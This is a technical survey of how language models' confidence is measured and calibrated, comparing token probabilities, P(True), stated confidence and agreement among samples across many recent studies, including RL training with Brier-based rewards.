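On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the calibration error and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by 1.1 with the template.

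With the template, both Gemma models were barely better calibrated than a model that is always certain, whose calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. The Qwen models were also close to this baseline. The two Llama models kept more useful variation in their probabilities.

Müller and colleagues found the same concentration of probability on one option in most of the model families they tested, but not in Mistral. They warn that rescaling cannot fix scores that no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. Sampling at a higher temperature can't fix them either, because temperature doesn't change how the next tokens rank. High temperatures can also ruin the output, and most models in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) rarely produced valid responses at temperatures well above 1.5.

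Post-training also raised the average calibration error of P(True) from 0.10 to 0.27, and the template brought it to 0.29. The template's effect was inconsistent here, since it lowered the error for three of the six models.

The template also affects P(True) by attributing the answer to either the model or the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. P(True) averaged 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and the calibration error was 9.8 points higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a P(True) 7.6 points higher for answers presented as its own.

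In this experiment the researchers attributed all four options to the model in turn, so the attribution carried no information about which one was right and gave no grounds for extra confidence. Some extra confidence could be reasonable for answers the model actually chose, if it is usually right. The bias was also harmful on grade-school mathematics problems, which have no listed options. P(True) was 19.5 points higher and calibration error was 14.2 points higher when answers were presented as the model's own.

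Only one option can be right, so the confidence levels for the four options should add up to 100%. For P(True) and two kinds of stated confidence, the average totals were between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Moving an answer to the user's part of the conversation is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't make the judgments coherent.

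### Which providers reveal the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities. Commercial access has become more limited, especially for models that reason:

- **OpenAI.** Developers following OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* must remove any request for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.
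- **Google.** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. Google has since withdrawn them for the Gemini 3 series, according to a reply on its developer forum to J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.
- **xAI.** Grok 4.20 and newer models ignore requests for token probabilities, according to xAI's *Inference API*.
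- **Anthropic.** Developers can call Claude models through software written for OpenAI's, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the field for token probabilities as always empty.
- **DeepSeek.** DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, in the reasoning as well as the answer.

Even where OpenAI provides token probabilities, they describe the model answering without reasoning, and its answers may be distributed differently with reasoning on. Developers who use Claude through the compatibility software can't see the token probabilities. However, Claude 4.7 and later models accept only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.99, so their repeated answers are sampled from nearly unmodified probabilities.

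## Confidence stated in words or numbers

A user can ask any chat model how sure it is, even when the provider hides the token probabilities. Asking once takes less compute than sampling repeatedly, but the number or phrase the model gives depends on both its uncertainty and how developers trained it to express confidence.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in its own arithmetic. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, each labelled with the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 answered correctly. On new questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated numbers had a mean squared error of 0.220, against 0.374 for the answer's token probability. On multiplication and division, the token probability did better, with an error of 0.104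 against 0.155 for the stated numbers. In another version, the model expressed its confidence by choosing one of five words. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than "lowest" to "highest", so the model did not need the words' ordinary meanings.

### Ways of asking

Most researchers now prompt the model to state its confidence, without special training. The prompt may ask for confidence before the answer, together with it, or in a later message that repeats the answer. As in *CALIBER*, a number given before the answer should express confidence about the question, while one given afterwards should express confidence about a particular answer.

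The confidence a coherent model states before answering equals the average of the confidences it would state after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of giving that answer. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.70, "Lyon" with 0.20 and "Marseille" with 0.10, and would then state confidences of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. It should state 0.69 beforehand. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering, using 1,800 samples per subject. Confidence stated afterwards was better calibrated and predicted errors better in nearly all settings. The gains were mostly modest, and were largest in mathematics, where working through the problem reveals the most.

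The format varies too. The model usually gives a number from 0 to 100. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it instead chooses from ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). In one prompt from *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), the model must give two guesses with a probability for each, which makes it consider an alternative.

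A model can also hedge in the answer itself. In an example from *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the white box is ruled out. "It might be in the blue box" is then correct, while "It is in the blue box" is overconfident. Hedges are natural to read but hard to score, because "might" has no agreed probability. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore maps each hedge to a distribution of values.

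According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt's tone can raise a model's stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token probabilities. Telling the model to reflect its internal probabilities is not enough to make the stated number follow them.

### A few round numbers

A model's stated confidence is itself a sampled output, so asking for it again on the same question can produce a different number. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) measured the standard deviation of repeated self-ratings within each question. For Claude, this standard deviation averaged 0.021 on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro and 0.127 on GPQA.

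Across different questions, however, the confidence numbers that models state vary little. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on three datasets. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

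When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, so that 60 meant no confidence, the models' answers still clustered near the top. On that scale, 95 corresponds to a confidence of only 0.875. A model that gives 95 on both scales is repeating a common answer without adjusting it to the new scale.

Every model had higher metacognitive efficiency when it stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. Metacognitive efficiency compares how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could do so given the model's performance on the task. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains are small, and the measure is hard to interpret here because Dai and Wang calculate both quantities in the comparison from the same confidence numbers, using different cut-offs.

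When confidence values cluster, users have less control over how many doubtful answers they discard. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label sentences from a sentiment dataset. The model used eight different confidence values and gave more than half of its labels a confidence of exactly 95%. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user would have to discard 39.7%, because no confidence value lay between the two cut-offs.

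### Averaging for a finer score

When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the digits it could have written instead. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over them:

confidence = Σ_d 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d · P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3. After the 9, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The formula gives 87 + 4 = 91, even though the model wrote 95.

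This is only an approximation, because the units digit depends on the tens digit. If an 8 were always followed by a 0, the true average would be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 80 = 89.8. Commercial interfaces usually return probabilities only along the text the model wrote, so the probabilities of the units digits that would have followed an 8 are unavailable. The formula also needs changing for a model that often answers 100. With full access, a researcher can avoid both problems by reading the probability of every percentage from 0 to 100, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do.

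On the sentiment data, averaging raised the number of distinct values from 8 to at least 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the labels. The finer values were hardly more accurate over four datasets, where AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670 and calibration error stayed at about 0.23. Averaging four sampled ratings gave an AUROC of 0.678 and a calibration error of 0.238, but took four times as much computation as the digit method.

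Neither kind of averaging can remove a bias that all the ratings share. If a model's ratings average 92 on answers that are right 60% of the time, more samples will only give a more precise estimate of that average.

### When the model computes its confidence

A model could work out its confidence when asked for it, or compute it along with the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. They concentrated on the line break right after the answer, which comes before the request for a rating. In models of this kind, the activity at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so activity at the line break can't be a response to the request.

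Three interventions suggest that the model has already encoded its confidence there:

- **Steering.** They added a pattern of activity associated with high or low confidence at the line break. The stated confidence rose or fell accordingly, while the same change one token later had no effect.
- **Swapping.** They replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a question on which the model had been unsure. Its rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.
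- **Blocking.** They prevented the position that produces the rating from reading the question and answer directly. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing it from reading the line break changed about 21%.

Experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral also pointed to the line break. Kumaran and colleagues call this the dominant route in the settings they studied, but not the only one. The 21% figure supports that caution, since blocking left most ratings unchanged.

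The stored signal is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%, though this comparison favours the activity because it consists of thousands of numbers. Stronger evidence is that intervening at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Stated confidence was still less accurate than the average token log-probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

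### What the stored signal is about

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted linear predictors of accuracy and stated confidence to the internal activity of three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The accuracy predictor worked well, with a correlation of 0.80 between its output and the share of 50 attempts that the model got right. But the two predictors used almost perpendicular directions in the space of the model's activity. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04.

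This suggests that the models contain information about their accuracy that the stated number doesn't reflect. The geometry alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also fitted the two predictors on different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating.

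A second comparison used the same prompt for both directions. When the model only rated its confidence, the direction from low to high confidence partly matched the direction from low to high accuracy, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in one response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Asking for the rating in a separate run may therefore be safer for small models. Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy predictor to set how far to steer the stated number, and report that this improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. This improvement is better evidence than the cosines that the model has information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't use.

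A model's stated confidence may indicate whether it will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tested this by having a model answer a question and rate its confidence, then later choose between showing the answer to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". For four non-reasoning models on two datasets, the numerical rating typically predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.20. The median difference for token probabilities was 0.02.

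A simple threshold could produce this pattern. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, whether or not they track correctness. The study therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decisions but was almost unrelated to correctness. In Gemma 4, steering the model along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers.

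The study concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit, but a sincere and mistaken estimate of correctness would behave in much the same way. A person who wrongly believes an answer is right will rate it highly and stand by it, so the rating and the commitment will predict each other better than either predicts whether the answer is correct. The experiments show that the stated number is connected to the model's behaviour, which is one mark of a belief, but that it is a poor guide to accuracy without further training.

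### Rewarding an accurate number

Reinforcement learning can train the number directly by using a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine a reward for correctness with a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is:

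p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only (q − p)² depends on q, and it is smallest at q = p.

With q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with p = 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, and one with p = 0.2 earns 0.04. The correctness term is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0, while the answer with p = 0.7 would lose 0.21 on average.

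The logarithmic score is also proper, but it fails when combined with a correctness reward. For an answer with p = 0.5, the expected reward would be 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule such as the Brier score avoids this problem if the correctness reward is large enough.

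They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, the error a model with that accuracy would have if it always claimed certainty. The new reward gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an error of 0.03. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

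On six other datasets the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. The model had learned something general about its reliability, but its numbers were still too inaccurate to treat as probabilities on unfamiliar questions.

### Values the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values were as concentrated at the high end for wrong answers as for right ones.

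They show that this slows learning. If the model states value i with probability πᵢ and that value earns an expected reward of uᵢ, the slope of the average reward J with respect to the value's logit is:

∂J/∂(logit i) = πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right and the model can state a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.30. The slope is 0.004 if the model states 0.30 only 1% of the time, and about 25 times as large, 0.106, if it states each value half the time.

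Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and give each response a target confidence, which is the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. On a question the model gets right 70% of the time, a right response has a target of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35. The average target is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70, the same as the success rate. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value and train on the reasoning only when the response is correct, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

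For Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics datasets and eight others, the results were:

| Further training | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Brier-based reward | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier-based reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

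CalibSFT also improved calibration and AUROC with four other reinforcement-learning methods. The bottleneck is only partial. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not rise during training with the Brier-based reward alone, but on the mathematics benchmarks the trained model's AUROC was still 0.10 above the original model's.

### Teaching a model to report on its own samples

It takes less computation to sample many answers once, during training, and teach the model to state in a single response what the samples showed. Cacioli (2026) tried this in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* with Gemma 3 4B. Before this training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli drew ten answers and converted the number of correct ones into a target confidence, from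 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. With this filter, AUROC fell to 0.509, close to chance, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model could minimize its training loss by almost always stating 95%.

Cacioli then removed the filter, and AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so learning the format can't explain the gain. But the model trained on the unshuffled targets had learned little more than a yes-or-no judgment. It stated 5% on 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% on 498. It was right on 22% of the first group and 77% of the second, for a calibration error of about 0.18. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. Because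 Cacioli changed the method after seeing the first result, the gain needs replication.

Despite the title, the targets measure how many answers are correct, not how many agree, so computing them requires an answer key. Ten identical wrong answers have an agreement score of 1 but a target of 5%. The AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for the ten samples is not a fair benchmark for repeated sampling, since a user without the answer key can't compute that score.

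### Accuracy or the answer distribution

A number trained in any of these ways is an estimate of accuracy. It can differ from the model's answer distribution in either direction:

| Answer | Share of the model's samples | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| A misconception the model always repeats | 1 | No |
| "Heat", when the model divides its answers evenly among heat, fuel and oxygen | 0.33 | Yes |

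Like P(True), a stated confidence trained with a Brier reward should be near 1 for "heat". For the misconception, it should be 0.8 if the model can't distinguish this question from others that it gets right 80% of the time. It should be lower if the model can recognize a kind of question it usually gets wrong, even though its samples all agree.

Training a model to describe its own distribution would require a different target. The agreement score would work without an answer key, but it would teach the model to state high confidence in every misconception it repeats.

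Researchers call a match between a model's wording and its internal confidence faithful calibration. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual score for a response with L statements:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/L) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If the share of samples is taken as the internal confidence, a model that states its misconception with complete decisiveness scores 1. If it hedges, with a decisiveness of 0.3, it scores only 0.3, although the hedge would serve the user better. The score also depends on how researchers estimate internal confidence. With two estimators, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models understated their internal confidence more often than they overstated it, whereas the usual complaint is that they are overconfident relative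 to their accuracy.

If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's stated confidences in different answers can't all be correct when they add up to more than 1, whether they're meant as probabilities of being right or as shares of the samples. Damani and colleagues found that after training with their reward, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on other datasets.

Even a perfectly faithful number would leave out most of the answer distribution, because "70% sure of Paris" doesn't show whether the alternative is Lyon or Marseille. *SelfReflect* (2025) proposes that a model instead summarize all the answers it might give and state which it finds most likely, and introduces a measure of how closely such a summary matches the distribution.

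## The three kinds of confidence compared on the same answers

Early studies disagreed about which kind of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) summarizes three of them. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities. Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities were better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among samples was better than stated confidence.

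These studies used similar names for different measurements. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they compared stated confidence with the frequency of each answer in ten samples. Ni and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, using a prompt that also asked whether the model was certain.

### Same answers, different prompts

Kim and Kang tested how much such choices matter. They used five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations. Each model gave a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. These are the averages over the 20 combinations:

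| Text before the answer | Mean token probability | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.56 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones with the question alone, but token probability looks better with the full prompt. Most of the change comes from the instruction to answer briefly, probably because a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a sentence, which makes a bare "Paris" improbable whether or not it is right.

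The full prompt is the fairest choice for judging a model's own answers, because a token probability measures how readily the model gives an answer only if it is computed with the prompt that produced that answer. With the full prompt, token probability ranked these answers somewhat better than stated confidence did.

The average calibration error of token probability was 0.31 with both the question alone and the full prompt, but mean token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the question alone and above accuracy in all 20 with the full prompt. When Kim and Kang corrected the scores from one prompt, a correction fitted with the other prompt worked less well than one fitted with the same prompt.

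On TriviaQA, models also stated 11 percentage points more confidence in a correct answer when it appeared in the dataset's main spelling than when it appeared as the first listed alternative. The choice of prompt mattered much less for multiple-choice questions, where it never changed which score had the higher AUROC. None of the models reasoned before answering.

### Same scores, different metrics

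A ranking can change even when every score stays the same. Merdjanovska and colleagues evaluated their classification scores by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a user rejects more of the least confident ones.

Coarse scores leave gaps in the curve. Suppose four samples agree on 80 of 100 labels, and 75% of those 80 are right. The 80 labels share the same score, so no threshold can separate them, and rejecting half of them at random would leave accuracy at 75% on average. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the user has rejected everything. A straight line from 75% to 100% gives an average accuracy of 87.5% over that stretch, which adds an unjustified 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10 to the area. A stepped line avoids this by staying at 75% until the end.

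With Qwen3-32B on four datasets, the change from straight lines to steps had this effect:

| Score | Area, straight lines | Area, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence with two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

When the area was calculated with steps instead of straight-line interpolation, agreement fell from best to worst and was only slightly better than random numbers, which scored 0.652. Agreement also fell from best to worst with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Merdjanovska and colleagues found straight-line interpolation in the public code of several earlier studies, so published rankings based on this area may favour agreement.

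Calibration error can mislead in the other direction. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.037 and agreement among ten samples had 0.070, yet agreement had the better Brier score. The Brier score splits into three parts:

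Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is large when a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones well. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, which was 28%, so it equals 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.20 for every score. Stated confidence had a reliability of 0.002 and a resolution of 0.032, for a Brier score of 0.17. Agreement had a reliability of 0.008 and a resolution of 0.064, for a Brier score of 0.15. Stated confidence seemed well calibrated because, once recalibrated, it stayed close to the overall accuracy on most questions.

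### Two signals in reasoning models

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison between answer agreement and stated confidence. It covers three open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects (STEM), and six in a group labelled humanities that includes law and business.

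They drew ten responses to each question, each with its own reasoning, answer and stated confidence. Then they repeatedly picked up to eight of the ten at random and scored the most common answer among them. Agreement was that answer's share of the responses, and stated confidence was the average of the numbers given with it. A combined score was the plain average of the two. The AUROC figures, averaged over models and tasks, were:

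| Score | Responses | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score from two responses did better than either signal alone from eight responses. Using fewer responses saves computation, because a reasoning model generates a long chain of reasoning for each one. The result hardly depended on how Del and colleagues weighted the two signals, as long as both had some weight.

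The gain in mathematics from 0.713 to 0.842 comes partly from sampling a second response and partly from measuring agreement. With two responses, stated confidence alone scored 0.734 in mathematics, 0.758 in STEM and 0.704 in the humanities. Adding agreement, still using two responses, raised these scores by 0.108, 0.044 and 0.045.

The mathematics average also depends heavily on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems that makes up a third of it. gpt-oss-20b got about 98% of these problems right when it had several responses, so its AUROC on AIME depends on roughly one wrong answer. On the other two mathematics tasks, the combined score from two responses averages 0.816, barely above the 0.812 from eight stated confidences. Its advantage over two stated confidences falls to 0.051, about the same as in the other subjects.

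AIME and law are also exceptions to the finding that stated confidence generally beats agreement. On AIME, agreement between two responses scored 0.826, against 0.817 for eight stated confidences. The prompt may be part of the reason, because a simpler request for confidence worked much better on AIME. On law, eight stated confidences scored 0.594, against 0.668 for agreement among eight responses. Agreement was also slightly ahead on physics and engineering. The combined score from two responses beat the best single signal from eight on 14 of the 17 tasks, all except AIME, law and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

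### Why the combination helps

Del and colleagues measured agreement from only two to eight responses, which makes it coarse. With two responses, for example, it can only be 0.5 or 1. Stated confidence could therefore add information to measured agreement even if answer frequencies reflected the model's whole belief, so the gain from combining the two is not strong evidence against that reading.

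An invented example shows how much a coarse confidence score can lower AUROC. Suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with two possible answers. On easy questions it gives its usual answer 98% of the time, and the usual answer is right for 98% of the questions. On hard questions both figures are 80%. A score equal to the exact frequency, 0.98 or 0.80, would have an AUROC of 0.73 for predicting whether the usual answer is right. Agreement between two samples would have an AUROC of only 0.56, because the samples often agree on hard questions too. Agreement among eight samples would have an AUROC of 0.67.

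Now suppose the model's stated confidence equaled the exact frequency. Adding it to the agreement among eight samples would raise the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73, although it would contain nothing that unlimited sampling would not reveal. Del and colleagues found similar gains, 0.065 in STEM and 0.057 in the humanities, when they added stated confidence to agreement among eight responses. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that gains of this size don't prove that stated confidence carries separate information.

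Another result fits this explanation. The rank correlation between agreement and stated confidence rose with the number of responses, as it should if extra samples give a finer measure of something the stated confidence already reflects. Combining the two also helped most where their correlation was lowest.

Qwen3-30B-A3B's results on grade-school mathematics are harder to explain by coarseness alone. Extra samples hardly improved agreement, which scored 0.570 with two responses, 0.586 with five and 0.597 with eight, while eight stated confidences scored 0.777. The model apparently repeated some errors so consistently that resampling rarely exposed them, but its stated confidence still separated many of them from right answers. The answer frequencies might still differ slightly, for example 99.9% for right answers and 97% for wrong ones, and eight samples would usually miss that difference.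 Testing this would require drawing hundreds of responses per question and checking whether stated confidence still improves the ranking.

A confidence score with more distinct values does not always rank cases better. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested this on 25 pairings of a model and a set of yes-or-no questions. A single stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 distinct thresholds. A second score combined the replies to ten narrower questions about each case, using a regression fitted to labelled examples. It gave up to 282 thresholds but ranked the cases worse than the single stated confidence in 18 of the 25 pairings. Asking ten paraphrases of the original question greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B's ranking on one dataset and worsened it on another.

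### When stated confidence adds nothing

Combining signals can help only if each carries some information. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), the stated confidence of an Apple on-device model averaged about 99%, and its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on mathematics. Agreement among five samples beat the best of several single-response scores by 0.194 on trivia and 0.108 on mathematics.

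*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested stated confidence in models that carry out tasks in several steps. Versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Llama rated their confidence after each run, and these ratings predicted failure about as well as chance or worse. Consistency across repeated runs predicted failure better for all three, though its AUROC was only 0.651 for Claude. A regression combining the two measures did no better than consistency alone.

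Long reasoning may explain part of the conflict between these results and those of Del and colleagues. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort at similar token budgets. With high effort, agreement was much less informative, while stated confidence remained highly informative. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers match each other more often. Reasoning can't explain the whole conflict, because GPT-5 is also a reasoning model. The way of asking may also contribute, since the agents gave their ratings in a separate request after finishing, and earlier experiments showed that the way of asking matters a lot.

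A combination of confidence signals fitted to one kind of question may fail on others. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals and found no gain outside the training subject. One likely reason is that a signal's relationship to correctness can change. In the same model, a higher answer log-probability predicted a right answer with reasoning switched off but an error with reasoning switched on. Del and colleagues' plain average has no fitted weights, so it avoids some of this risk, but it would still fail if one of its signals reversed.

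*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared three signals on 50 GPQA questions answered by gpt-4.1-mini, and the best signal depended on the measure. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being true. Stated confidence had the lowest error rate among its most confident answers, and a rank-based combination had the lowest calibration error. With so few questions, all the differences were within the margin of error.

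### Four signals in seven languages

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* offers a broader comparison, with 23 versions of models from five families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages, including English, Hindi and Japanese. The study compared four signals:

- the token probability of the chosen option letter
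- agreement among ten samples
- a stated percentage
- a stated hedge such as "possibly", converted to a distribution using native speakers' ratings

Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedges and percentages. It was also the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its lead over agreement is unsurprising, since ten samples give only a rough estimate of a letter's probability. The study also sampled with each model's default settings, which can sharpen the distribution.

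The calibration error of the option-letter probabilities also depended on the prompt. It was 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter, but 0.28 when the prompt included examples of hedged answers and asked for a hedge as well as a letter. Asking a model to state its confidence can therefore make the token probabilities less calibrated, which distorts a comparison between the two.

The advantage of token probability disappeared when the models had to answer in their own words. Five instruction-tuned models answered 500 questions per language without seeing the options. The mean probability of the answer's tokens had a calibration error of 0.537, against 0.490 for hedges. Their AUROCs were 0.554 and 0.564, so both were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study suggests that mean token probability mostly reflects fluency, since common filler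 words have high probabilities even when the answer is wrong. Kim and Kang obtained much better results from token probabilities, but their prompt asked for the shortest possible guess, which leaves little room for filler.

Instruction tuning generally made token probability and agreement better at ranking answers but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of percentages and hedges. A ranking of the four signals for base models may therefore not hold for the chat models that most people use.

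English had the lowest calibration error, though its lead over French was not statistically significant. Differences between languages remained after the study controlled for accuracy. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found a larger gap for African languages. On exam questions in those languages, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.561, against 0.429 for token probability, while the two were about equal in English. The extra error in stated confidence remained on questions where both prompts led to the same answer, so different answers can't fully explain it.

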